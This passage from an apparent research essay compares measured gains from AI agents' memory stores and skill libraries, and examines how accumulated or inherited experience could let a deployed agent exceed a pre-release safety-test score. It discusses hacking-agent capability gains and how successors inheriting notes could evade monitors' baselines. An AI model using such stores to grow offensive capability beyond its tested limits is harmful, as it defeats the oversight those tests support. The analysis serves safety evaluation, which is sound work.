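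Continual-ARC is harder to dismiss as out of date because its researchers also tested GPT-6 Luna. The model saved almost nothing in any of the three frameworks when it chose what to store. When the researchers told it to keep one checked program per puzzle, it saved between 62% and 72% on new inputs for familiar puzzles, as *Told what to keep, they keep it* describes.

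## How large the measured gains are, and whether stronger models gain more

Published results on experience libraries vary as widely as GPT-6 Luna's savings did under different instructions. Some agents do worse with a library than without one, while others gain around 20 percentage points. This spread comes partly from real differences between agents and partly from how researchers set up the comparison.

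### The main measurements

| Study | Model | Task | Without → with experience | Feedback | Test tasks compared with practice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory (2024), retested by Ouyang and colleagues in 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Using websites | 40.5% → 44.1%; 46.7% → 47.6%; 41.7% → 40.8% | A model's judgement of success | Different tasks, same websites |
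| ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025 | The same three | Using websites | 40.5% → 48.8%; 46.7% → 53.9%; 41.7% → 46.3% | A model's judgement of success | Different tasks, same websites |
| ACE, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Labelling financial documents | 70.7% → 76.7%; 70.7% → 67.3% | Correct answers; no correct answers | New items, same 139 labels |
| Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history | Six domains | Normalised gain of 25.4% | Results after each problem | New problems, same hidden structure |
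| Mirtaheri and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B with past attempts in its input | Software, apps, laboratory, database | 28.8% → 49.4% | Results of repeated attempts | Related tasks, same environment |
| *Learning on the Job*, 2026 | Mistral Large; Claude Sonnet 5 | Customer service | 2.6 times the success rate; 1.6 times | Feedback after each attempt | Same tasks, four times each |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5; Sonnet 5.5; Opus 5.5 | Questions about a database | 0.564 → about 0.82; 0.644 → 0.833; 0.655 → 0.838 | Correct answer after each question | New questions, same database |
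| Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, choosing its own notes | Grid puzzles | Saving of at most 1.7 points | Right or wrong, and examples on request | Same puzzles, new inputs |

The first two rows are directly comparable because Ouyang and colleagues ran both systems on the same tasks with the same models. ReasoningBank added between 4.6 and 8.3 points, while Agent Workflow Memory added 3.6 points at best and slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. ReasoningBank also reduced the average number of steps per task from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

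Smaller groups of tasks give less reliable figures. On the 29 tasks that involve several websites, ReasoningBank raised Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 13.8%, a difference of one more completed task.

### Two results on one scale

The scores in the table start from different levels and measure different things. Normalised gain corrects for the starting level. For ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Anthropic's experiment with Opus 5.5, the calculations are:

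ReasoningBank: (53.9 − 46.7) ÷ (100 − 46.7) = 7.2 ÷ 53.3 ≈ 14%

Anthropic: (0.838 − 0.655) ÷ (1 − 0.655) = 0.183 ÷ 0.345 ≈ 53%

The agent in Anthropic's experiment therefore achieved more than half of the improvement available to it, nearly four times ReasoningBank's share. Before normalisation, its gain was only two and a half times ReasoningBank's.

The tasks explain some of the difference. Requests on a website can have little in common, while every question in the database task concerns the same tables. The database score also rises when an agent uses fewer queries, so an agent that already answers correctly can still improve its score. A hacking test usually counts only success, so working faster would raise the score only if the agent had been running out of time or attempts.

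A single system's normalised gain can vary a lot between websites. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank achieved 30% of the available improvement on a discussion forum and 11% on a shop's administration pages.

### What can make a gain look too large

An agent that meets the same task again can succeed by recalling its earlier solution. Continual-ARC changes the input each time to prevent this, but a stored rule still works only for the puzzle it came from. Notes therefore brought large savings on familiar puzzles, but these barely carried over to new ones. Anthropic's database questions are an intermediate case. Each question is new, but one note about what a column means can help with many of them.

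Correct answers can also end up in the store. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent learned the right answer after every question, and 机器之心 reports that most of Opus 5's notes included answers to earlier questions. The gain is a fair estimate for a customer who will also supply answers, but most work comes with weaker feedback. In the financial task, ACE gained 6.0 points with access to the answers but lost 3.4 points without it.

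The problem is worse when someone repeats a safety test. If the agent in the opening case had kept notes on its first attempt at the hacking tasks, its second score would partly measure how well it remembered those tasks. The rise from 40% to 55% would then be weaker evidence about its general skill.

Some notes contain knowledge that the model already had from training. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze describes Claude Fable 5 playing Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. The model wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it. qingze credits half of the model's fluency to walkthroughs it had memorised. A reader of the notes could mistake this knowledge for something the agent had learned by playing. Comparing the run with a stateless one on the same game helps to separate the two, because the model has its training in both runs.

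Extra computation also inflates the measured gains. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent without memory succeeded on 40.5% of tasks, ReasoningBank on 48.8%, and its extended version, which makes five attempts at each task, on 51.8%. The extra attempts account for 3.0 points of the extended version's 11.3-point gain over the agent without memory, which had no such practice. A fair comparison would give both agents the same amount of computation and let the one without memory use it for more attempts or longer reasoning.

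A weak baseline can also exaggerate a gain. ReasoningBank's notes eventually included advice to check results against the task's requirements, which a competent tester could have put in the prompt from the start. Any gain from such advice is part of the elicitation gap.

### What can make a gain look too small

Most experiments report an average over the whole series of tasks, including the early ones, when the store is nearly empty. If the gain on task i is gᵢ and there are N tasks, the reported figure is:

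mean gain = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

If the gain starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the average gain is half the final gain. ReasoningBank's average gain of 8.3 points with Flash would then correspond to 16.6 points by the last task. If the agent learned everything useful from the first few tasks, its final gain would be only slightly above 8.3 points. A developer who wants to know how an agent will perform in month six needs the final gain. Lenton and colleagues measured this directly by freezing the store at the end of the series and testing the agent with it.

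A change in the environment partway through, as in the database task, can also lower the average because the agent has to replace some of its notes.

Some measured gains are low because the software does not use its memory properly. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that prime-agent ran for 600 sessions on Continual-ARC without creating the store meant to carry lessons between sessions. Those sessions therefore cannot show how much experience could add.

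The ReasoningBank tests used Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, which date from 2025. The small gains in those tests may no longer be informative if newer models make better use of the same kind of store.

### Anthropic's database experiment

Anthropic's experiments of November 2026 address most directly whether stronger models gain more. The researchers gave several generations of Claude the database task from Continual Learning Bench, run on Claude Managed Agents. Each question began a new session, and only the files in a memory folder carried over. After answering, the agent received the correct answer and could update its files.

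According to 机器之心, a successful agent that gets an answer wrong records the failure, forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it, and turns the result into a rule for later questions. The models improved at this gradually. Sonnet 4.6 wrote only untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed and wrote corrections after errors. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 completed every step.

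Without special instructions, Sonnet 4.6 got little from its folder because it read the files less than half the time before answering. Sonnet 5 read them about nine times in ten.

The Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* gives average rewards for the three newest models, and the gains can be calculated from these rewards.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
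|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

Asawa and colleagues had earlier tested Sonnet 4.6 on the same task with a notepad that the model maintained itself, and they reported that the model achieved only 11% of the available improvement. The two set-ups are not identical, but the difference between 11% and more than 50% is too large to dismiss.

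However, Sonnet 4.6 captured 44% in the same benchmark when it ran in Claude Code, which kept its earlier work in one long conversation. The older model could evidently learn a good deal from experience when that experience stayed in the conversation, but it was much worse at writing useful notes and going back to them. Newer models therefore seem to have improved largely in note-taking, which matters most in long deployments.

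Gains also stopped growing within Anthropic's own results. Opus 5.5 gained less than Opus 5, in absolute terms and as a share of the possible improvement. It scored higher without memory, and all three models scored almost the same with memory. They may have been close to the practical limit of the task. An agent that answered every question correctly with a single query would score about 0.93, and it would still have to explore the database at the start and again after the change.

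On this task, giving Opus 5 a memory folder raised the score by about 0.26, nearly three times the 0.091 gained by moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without memory. The older model with notes therefore scored well above the newer one without them, which is some evidence against the sceptic's argument that new models matter more than full stores. A test of Opus 5.5 with an empty store would have underestimated what Opus 5 could do with its notes, and what Opus 5.5 could do once it had filled a store of its own.

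### Instructions on what to record

The wording of the instructions also changed the gains. According to 机器之心, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 performed much better when the instructions merely mentioned the memory folder. The researchers then added specific rules, one at a time. When told to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory, presumably because they left out what they had confirmed, such as the meaning of a column or a query that worked.

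Sonnet 4.6 needed more help. Its score nearly doubled after the researchers told it to read its files before answering and to test its hypotheses explicitly. Some of that improvement may not come from memory, since an agent that tests its hypotheses could do better even with an empty folder. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell the stateless agent to test its hypotheses too.

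Anthropic now gives its leading models only brief guidance and leaves the rest to their judgement. GPT-6 Luna did well on Continual-ARC only after the researchers told it exactly what to keep, which seems to favour more detailed instructions, but the two instructions also differed in content. Keeping one checked program per puzzle preserves what the agent will need when the puzzle returns, whereas recording only failures discards useful material.

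Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this reading. Claude had to read the contracts in a simulated company acquisition, organise them into a set of linked pages, and write a legal brief from those pages. The original instructions did not say how much the contract terms mattered. Several agents wrote to one shared table of terms and overwrote each other's entries, and the brief covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Claude then studied the failures and rewrote the instructions to have one agent write a separate page for each contract and quote its terms exactly. The new brief covered more of the facts.

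A measured gain depends on the particular combination of model, software and instructions. If testers fill an experience library using a poor rule for what to save, they may conclude that experience hardly helps, while a customer using the same model with a better rule gets most of the benefit.

### What the Pokémon experiments add

The Pokémon Red experiment shows a similar change in note-taking over a much longer gap between models. Sonnet 3.7 kept 413 files in 225 folders, while Fable 5 kept about ten files. 机器之心 lists nine files in two folders plus a summary file at the top level, and Lorica gives the total as ten.

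Sonnet 3.7 recorded details that changed constantly, so its files soon went out of date. After about 10,000 steps, it began building its fourth main set of folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 left out anything visible on the screen, such as its position and money, and kept plans and tested methods. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one of the easiest Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded immediately, and wrote down the rule. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes and finished the game.

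The badge counts do not measure the gain from memory, because both models had a memory folder and Fable 5 may also have benefited from walkthroughs in its training data. The experiment is better evidence that a weaker model can waste effort on a store than of how much a stronger model gains from one.

On its launch page for Fable 5 in June 2026, quoted by the personal blog monkfrom.earth, Anthropic reported that memory files "improved its performance three times more than for Opus 4.8" in the card game Slay the Spire. This fits the idea that stronger models gain more from the same tool. But the size of the effect depends on how much Opus 4.8 gained. Fable 5 would have gained 6 points if Opus 4.8 gained 2, or 30 points if Opus 4.8 gained 10, and only the 30-point gain would use up the imaginary company's 10-point margin.

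### Why stronger models might gain more

An experience library helps only if the model is good at identifying what is worth saving, checking it, finding it again, and recognising when it no longer applies. Small improvements at each step can multiply. Suppose a model saves a useful rule, opens the right file, and applies the rule correctly, each with a 50% success rate. It benefits one time in eight. If each rate rises to 80%, it benefits about half the time. In this invented example, the model benefits about four times as often, although each success rate less than doubles.

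Letta, a company that sells software for agent memory, tested the last of these steps, whether models keep their stores in order. In one task, copies of the same rule appeared in three places, including the agent's prompt and a skill. Strong models such as Opus 5 removed the outdated versions and reorganised the store, while weaker models made minimal changes and left contradictory instructions behind. An agent with a tidy store should keep more of its gain when facts change.

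Developers can also train models to use notes better. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on AI memory, gave models a fixed set of good notes and a carefully chosen prompt, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to use the notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the trained models outperformed leading models that had the same notes.

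Training changed the model's weights, so the 7 to 20 points are not a gain from experience as defined here. But the notes stayed the same, so the untrained model had left much of their value unused. Engram, which has a commercial interest in these results, reports that the improvement also lasted when the notes changed. The model had apparently learned a general skill, including when to trust a note and when to go back to the original source. If developers train their next models this way, those models could gain more from stores of the same quality.

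### Results that do not fit the trend

The ReasoningBank tests provide a simple check of whether stronger models gain more, because all three models used the same memory system on the same tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it should have gained more if strength determined the size of the gain.

| Model | Score without memory | Normalised gain | Normalised gain with five attempts per task |
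|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 14% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 14% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 8% | 12% |

The stronger Gemini model gained no more than the weaker one in either version of the system. ReasoningBank retrieves notes automatically and sets out how the model should write them, which may leave a stronger model less room to use better judgement. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude had to decide what to write and what to open. The two findings are consistent if model strength matters most when the model manages its own memory.

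A small model can also gain a lot. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B captured 29% of the available improvement when its input included records of its past attempts. That is more than the best average on Continual Learning Bench. The model had many practice attempts at each task, and the software selected which ones to show it. Like Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, it did not have to organise the experience it used.

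GPT-6 Luna is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that newer models gain more. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that in the hermes-agent framework, where loading stored skills saved nothing, puzzles returned 175 times, and the agent received material about the specific puzzle on 46 of those occasions. On those 46, it solved 52% of the puzzles and used 72.7% of its budget. On the other 129, it solved 81% and used 37.8%. Some of this difference may arise because agents write more about puzzles they find hard.

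At low effort, the agent also called its code tool less often with memory on, 2.7 times per puzzle compared with 15.4 with memory off. Having a memory store seems to have led it to do less of the work that solves puzzles. A recent model can therefore retrieve notes reliably and still gain nothing if those notes are poor and replace active problem-solving.

Newer Claude models are much better at managing a folder of notes on a task where notes are useful, and one report from a card game supports this. Across developers, frameworks and tasks, however, stronger models do not consistently gain more. The gain can even fall when a model's score without memory rises towards the limit of a task, as with Opus 5.5.

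### Consolidation and raw logs

Kumar reports that "dreaming" added nothing to raw event logs when the model was strong. Stronger models may therefore need less help from consolidation, but the comparison was between two forms of stored experience, so it doesn't show whether stronger models gain less from memory in general. An agent that searches its old logs is still using experience, and it may do far better than an agent with no record at all.

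Anthropic's tests of consolidation gave mixed results. One test used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought. Agents running on Opus 5 spent up to 128 sessions reading the files and building a wiki, and the researchers then asked 25 questions about the files. 机器之心 reports the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What Claude could use | Share of criteria met |
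|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

The wiki improved greatly with more work, but on its own it never matched a search of the original files. Adding it to search raised the score by 8 points, a normalised gain of 17%. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, or half a million over the test's 25 questions. The wiki would have saved more tokens than it used only if each of the 128 sessions had used fewer than 4,000. It would make more sense for a company that asks thousands of questions.

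In another test, Claude answered 24 questions about company acquisitions, and more than half of the questions required information from several documents. It scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone, so the wiki closed about half of the gap to a perfect score. But the wiki brought no clear benefit on the single-document task mentioned earlier. In another case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into a 203 KB wiki, which saved no reading.

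These wikis came from documents other people had written, so the experiments show what organising information can add rather than what an agent learns from its own work. They suggest that consolidation helps when an answer depends on many scattered records and adds little when a search can find the answer in a single record. Kumar's finding and Anthropic's are compatible if the memory benchmarks Kumar used mostly test finding a single record.

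Consolidation can still help by removing errors, such as the misplaced building in Pokémon Red. In the run that kept the uncorrected note, Claude fell back to an earlier road three times, retreated to a previous town, and never reached the next city. This is a single case, but one such error can block all further progress, and an average over many short tasks would hardly show it.

For safety testing, the form in which experience is stored matters less than how much it changes the agent's score. If a strong model can learn from raw logs, an evaluator who examines only the tidy notes may miss much of what the agent can use. A customer who has switched off dreaming but kept six months of logs still has an experience library.

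### What a small gain means for the next model

Developers may be tempted to measure the gain from experience once and allow for the same amount in later releases. The database results show how badly this could go wrong. Suppose the company in the opening case had measured a normalised gain of 11%, the notepad figure for Sonnet 4.6. For an agent that scores 40% with an empty store, it would expect:

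0.40 + 0.11 × 0.60 ≈ 0.47

That is below the danger level of 50%, so a 10-point margin would look sufficient. Now suppose that the next model also scores 40% in the test but uses its notes as well as Opus 5.5 did:

0.40 + 0.53 × 0.60 ≈ 0.72

The required margin rises from about 7 points to 32, although the test score is the same. In practice, a better model would probably also start from a higher score. Gains on a hacking test may be smaller than on a database that the agent sees every day, so neither figure is a forecast for the company's agent. But applying one model's gain to another could cause the same error with any task.

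It is no safer to assume that a newer model will match an older model's large gain. Opus 5's gain of about 0.26 would have overstated the gain of Opus 5.5, which already performed better without notes. A developer who kept using the older figure might impose strict safeguards that the new agent did not need.

Evaluators could look for early signs, such as whether the model reads its files without a reminder, tests its guesses and removes outdated rules. Sonnet 5 opened its notes about twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. A tester could detect that change in a short trial, long before the store filled up. The trial would not measure the eventual gain, but it would show the developer that the previous model's figure no longer applies.

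## Whether experience helps on new tasks, in other models and for other users

A store of experience makes an old safety test score too low only if what the agent learned at work also helps with the tasks in the test. Suppose the agent in the opening case improves by 30 points on its customer's own systems. If its notes cover only those systems, it will still solve about 40% of the original hacking tasks, and the old score remains a fair measure of its general ability. If half of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar software, it will solve about 55% of those tasks, and the old score will be about 15 points too low.

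Whether an experience library helps other models and users affects how many agents a pre-release test underestimates, and how soon. An agent that benefits only from a library it wrote itself has to build up experience before it can outperform its test result, but if any agent can benefit from an existing library, a new agent can outperform its result within its first day of work.

### From learning tasks to harder ones

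*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a few attempts at a task into skills that work elsewhere. Its 180 tasks cover six kinds of work, including repairing code, calling online services and scheduling meetings. Each kind has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure.

The agent begins with three learning tasks. After an attempt, a separate call to a model reads a summary of the log and the feedback from an automatic checker, and may write or revise a skill. The researchers then freeze the store and give the agent three harder tasks from the same family:

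- In the first, the context has changed, and a broader request does not mention that the skill is needed.
- In the second, a misleading shortcut passes superficial checks but gives a bad result.
- In the third, the agent has to combine the skill with others.

The table averages the published results for ten models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the agent could read | Changed context | Misleading shortcut | Combined skills | All harder tasks |
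|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3% | 43.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 37.0% | 38.3% | 21.0% | 32.1% |
| Its own skills, revised after every learning task | 40.7% | 41.0% | 23.7% | 35.1% |
| Summarised records of its attempts | 42.4% | 44.7% | 25.7% | 37.6% |

When agents that revised their skills after failures repeated the learning tasks with the finished store, they scored 4 points higher than agents without skills. On the harder tasks, they scored 2.6 points lower. Revising after every task turned that loss into an average gain of 0.4 points, with five models improving and three getting worse. Each model faced only 30 harder tasks of each type, so a single task moves one of its scores by 3.3 points.

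Scores fell most on tasks with misleading shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gained 6.7 points when the context changed but lost 13.3 on the shortcut tasks. Agents struggled to combine skills whether or not they had a store, and none completed a combined task in communication and scheduling in any condition.

Records of past attempts helped more than the skills distilled from them. Lei and colleagues infer that distilling discards details the agent would have needed later. Making agents save more scripts and reference files did not reliably fix this. Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries and scored 27.8% with it, down from 35.6% without skills.

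### Why some skills carry over

How much of a task each skill covers may explain part of the poor transfer. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills distilled from whole tasks with those distilled from single sub-tasks, using 11 models on office work, data science and simulated apps. Text skills from whole tasks lowered average success from 22.1% to 20.9%, while text skills from sub-tasks raised it from 24.8% to 26.7%. In both cases, skills stored as code did worse than those stored as text.

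These averages hide large effects in the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the simulated apps, its score fell from 68.1% to 52.3% with code skills from whole tasks, but rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with code skills from sub-tasks. A tester who tried only the skills from whole tasks could conclude that experience harms the model and miss a gain of about 9 points.

Feng and colleagues also propose a score for how useful a skill is likely to be:

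utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that the skill resembles its closest task more than two randomly chosen tasks resemble each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's resemblance is spread over all the tasks. A note about one customer's payroll server has high specificity and low abstractness, while "check your work" has low specificity and high abstractness. The sub-task agent's success rate was 22.8% on the group of tasks whose retrieved skills had the lowest utility and 31.0% on the group with the highest. A tester needs only the skills and the task descriptions to calculate the score, so they could estimate how relevant a customer's store is to a hacking test without running the agent.

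Experience transfers much better when the new tasks belong to the same job. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a memory from an agent's failures on 16 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. A second agent diagnosed each failure and proposed changes, which the software tested on 12 further tasks before accepting them. On 86 tasks not used in this process, the agent solved 54.1% with an empty memory and between 63.1% and 71.5% with most versions of the full memory. One version never reached the agent because of a technical fault, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the empty memory's.

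The 86 tasks involved different customers and orders but the same shop, tools and rules. On airline tasks, where the agent already solved 73% to 81% of the unseen cases, the memory brought no measurable gain. Yu and colleagues also tried 87 terminal tasks that shared no tools or policies, so lessons from one could not help with another. They let the agent learn only from its own failed attempts at each task. With four attempts it solved 53 tasks, compared with 51 when it retried without learning.

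These results suggest that the agent in the opening case is more worrying than an office assistant with an equally full experience library. The agent's daily work is finding security faults, so the original hacking test would be more like the tasks it has already done. An assistant that books meetings would probably have stored little that helps on the same test.

### Skills that people curate

Lei and colleagues also gave agents a curated skill for each family, which a model drafted and people refined. These skills covered the basic procedure and deliberately left gaps for the agent to fill. Used unchanged, they lowered success on the harder tasks by 2.4 points. When the agent revised them after every learning task, success rose by 0.8 points, only slightly more than the 0.4-point gain from skills the agent wrote itself.

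Skills written by people helped far more than skills written by models in another benchmark, *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 100 variants of 20 tasks, and succeeded on 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. When six models wrote the skills using four methods, its average success rate for each method was between 27% and 31%. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which closed about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones.

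The two benchmarks tested human-written skills in very different ways. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with the human-written one, which guaranteed a wide gap between results with and without the skill. Their task variants changed only details such as the input data. *SkillEvolBench* used deliberately incomplete skills and tested them on tasks meant to expose their limits.

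The wide gap matters for safety tests because someone other than the agent might fill the store. Skills written by an expert are a form of elicitation, since they do not come from the agent's own work, but they can be stored in the same folder as its notes. A tester who lets an agent build its own library may therefore miss most of what a knowledgeable attacker could add.

### From one model to another

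*Learning on the Job* provides the clearest evidence that one model can use another's experience. Its agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, each in conversation with a customer played by another model. The agents had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. The agent without memory could search the same documents, so access to them does not explain any gain from memory.

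Each agent completed four rounds of all 97 tasks. After each conversation, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

With corrections, Mistral Large's average success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0%, the 2.6-fold improvement mentioned at the start. With only the verdict, it reached 10.3%. Of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory failed in all four rounds, the agent with corrections solved 22 at least once, and the agent with only verdicts solved five. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second run without memory might also have solved a few of the 84. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

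The researchers then gave each of the two stores built with corrections to the other model, which could read it but not change it.

| Model | Without a store | With the other model's store |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 5's store, Mistral Large outperformed Sonnet without a store. Sonnet, the stronger model, also gained from Mistral's notes, because the two had solved partly different tasks. On tasks that only the other model had solved alone, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts with the borrowed store. For Sonnet, that figure comes from only seven tasks.

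Both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so the experiment measures transfer between models, not to new tasks. Its first round suggests that the rules hardly helped with new tasks. By the end of that round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral Large solved nine tasks with corrections, compared with six without memory. The test also covered only one field, where feedback was perfectly reliable, and ran each condition once. It came from The Memory Company, which makes the memory system it used.

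Other experiments show that notes from another model can lower performance. In *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen2.5 model scored 42.7% on a set of programming problems without memory and 34.1% with notes from a larger model of the same family. On competition mathematics, it scored 60.0% with its own notes and 50.6% with the larger model's. Chang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to notes mixing knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. When they built notes by comparing both models' attempts at the same problems, the small model reached 74.4% in programming and 67.0% in mathematics, and the larger one improved too. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' work, and between 36.0% and 59.4% with skills from a single model.

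The Qwen2.5 models are old, and newer ones seem better at using notes they did not write. Yu and colleagues gave leading models the memory they had built with a mid-sized model, without adapting it. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 72.4% alone and 87.9% with the memory, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 58.3% to 76.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. These results slightly overstate the memory's benefit, because the full set of tasks includes the 16 that the memory came from. The memory also came with software for tracking progress through a task, so not all of the gain came from stored skills.

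### Stores that outlive their models

A customer who replaces a model has no reason to delete the old model's notes, and the new model can usually read them. The developer may have tested the new model with an empty store, but on its first day of use it could have access to notes from six months of another model's work.

Suppose that the successor to the agent in the opening case scores 46% in the hacking test, again below the danger level of 50%. From Mistral Large's store, Claude Sonnet 5 achieved a normalised gain of:

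(0.314 − 0.248) ÷ (1 − 0.248) ≈ 9%

The same share of the successor's room for improvement would take it past the danger level:

0.46 + 0.09 × 0.54 ≈ 0.51

This example is hypothetical, since nobody has measured how much one model's hacking notes help another. The first agent took months to cross the threshold, so someone monitoring it might have noticed its scores rising. A successor that inherited its notes would start above the threshold, so monitors would have neither that time nor any earlier scores for comparison.

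When a new model inherits its predecessor's store of experience, that experience can keep accumulating through several generations of models. This also weakens the sceptic's argument that models are replaced too quickly for much experience to build up. A developer who wants the test to match deployment would have to give the agent an inherited store, or at least state that the result assumes an empty one.

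### Private stores and a common pool

When each customer has a private store, most agents can use only what they learned from their own work, while a common pool lets every agent read what any of them has learned. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using 20 simulated users of an agent that navigates websites. They varied how much experience each user's agent had with the sites in the test.

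| Test tasks on sites the agent already had experience of | Gain from adding a common pool |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 points |
| About half | 1.3 points |
| Nearly all | −0.1 points |

In this experiment, the pool mainly filled gaps in agents' experience. It would therefore do little for a security firm whose agent had already spent six months finding faults, but it could help a new customer without that experience a great deal. Pooling can bring many agents closer to the most experienced agent's score, even though it may not raise that score. With private stores, a developer has to worry about a few unusual customers, but a pool makes those customers' skills available to everyone.

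Pools also spread mistakes. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with records of agents' own attempts, success fell by 5.9 points with the pool and 1.5 points with private stores. The agents with private stores had no notes on the relevant sites in either case, so the change affected them less. Agents that could see other users' preferences sometimes applied them to the wrong person, even though the entries were labelled and the instructions prohibited it. Procedures can also be specific to a user. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* found that a skill for handling PDF files, refined for one professional role, lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another, because one role needed summaries and the other needed data.

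How agents share experience also matters. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of a set of general assistant questions without memory and 52.2% with experience shared between agents. Every other memory method in the comparison scored below the agent with no memory.

There is little evidence that a pool that updates itself works better. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, an agent studied everyone's sessions, proposed changes to the shared skills, and kept those that did better in a trial. The reported scores rose by 6 to 12 points in four categories of work. However, the score for safety tasks rose from 24% to 32% after a night when the system added no new skills and only reran the old ones. Part of the increase in search tasks, from 30.0% to 34.6%, also followed such a night. The system kept the best result so far and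 never reported a decline, so chance variation may account for much of the improvement.

### Public skill collections

Anyone can also download skills from public marketplaces, in an open format introduced by Anthropic. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 listings in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. *Context Matters* (2026) gathered 238,180 different skills from several marketplaces and found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer at their listed locations.

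Public skills vary in quality. The format places few limits on what the instructions contain, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) argues that this freedom allows large differences in quality. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability. That figure concerns the danger to people who install a skill and does not measure whether the skill makes an agent better at attacking others.

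There is much less evidence on how much public skills improve agents. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by the software company LangChain in which coding agents completed 82% of tasks with skills and 9% without, but those skills were not a random sample from a marketplace. The results on curated skills suggest that a typical downloaded skill would help little on an unrelated task, while a good skill that matches the task could help a lot. An attacker can choose from hundreds of thousands of public skills and needs to find only one that fits the task.

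Unlike private experience, public skills are available to testers on the day of the test, so leaving them out creates an ordinary elicitation gap. But testers cannot download skills published after that day. How those later skills reach agents depends on the system. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes between registries where users choose skills and systems such as *SkillClaw* that send updates to every agent. In the second kind, an agent's abilities can change overnight without any decision by the customer.

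## Whether the gains reach dangerous capabilities

Most of the measured gains from experience come from harmless work, such as answering questions about a database or serving a shop's customers. The company in the opening case needs to know how much a store adds to an agent's ability to carry out cyberattacks. To measure this directly, testers would give the same unfamiliar hacking tasks to two copies of an agent, one with a store from months of security work and one with an empty store, and allow both the same number of attempts. Published experiments cover only parts of this comparison, and nearly all of them are in cybersecurity.

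### An early study with eight GPU-hours

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with little money and no outside help. They allowed eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and attempted capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. Its success rate rose by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, which puts it above 81%.

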